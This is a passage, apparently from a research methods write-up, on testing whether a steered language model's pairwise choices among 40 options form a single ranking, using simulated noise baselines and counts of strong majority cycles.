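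To check whether there are more majority cycles than noise would produce, the experimenter simulates replies from the fitted utilities, with the same position bias and number of replies per pair, and counts the cycles in each simulation. Chawla and colleagues used a simulated baseline for the same purpose, but theirs did not allow each option its own noise level, and the simulation should. An observed count above nearly all the simulated ones is evidence against a single ranking, while a count within their range is compatible with one.

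The total number of cycles becomes uninformative when choices are very noisy. With ties broken at random, coin flips would produce about 2,470 majority cycles among 40 options, close to the maximum of 2,660. Counting strong cycles separately helps. In a strong cycle, each option beats the next in at least 15 of 20 replies. Coin flips would produce only about 0.2 of these among all 9,880 triples, and a model that always chose the option listed first would produce none, because every pair would be tied. Even a few strong cycles would therefore be worth retesting with fresh replies. If they persisted at one strength and were absent without steering, that strength would be outside the usable range, even if the text were fluent.

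Testing four strengths in each direction, in both arms, plus one unsteered run would take 265,200 choices, not counting those made with the random vectors. The experimenter should set the cut-offs beforehand and confirm the chosen range on new replies, because the best of many noisy results is likely to look better than it is.
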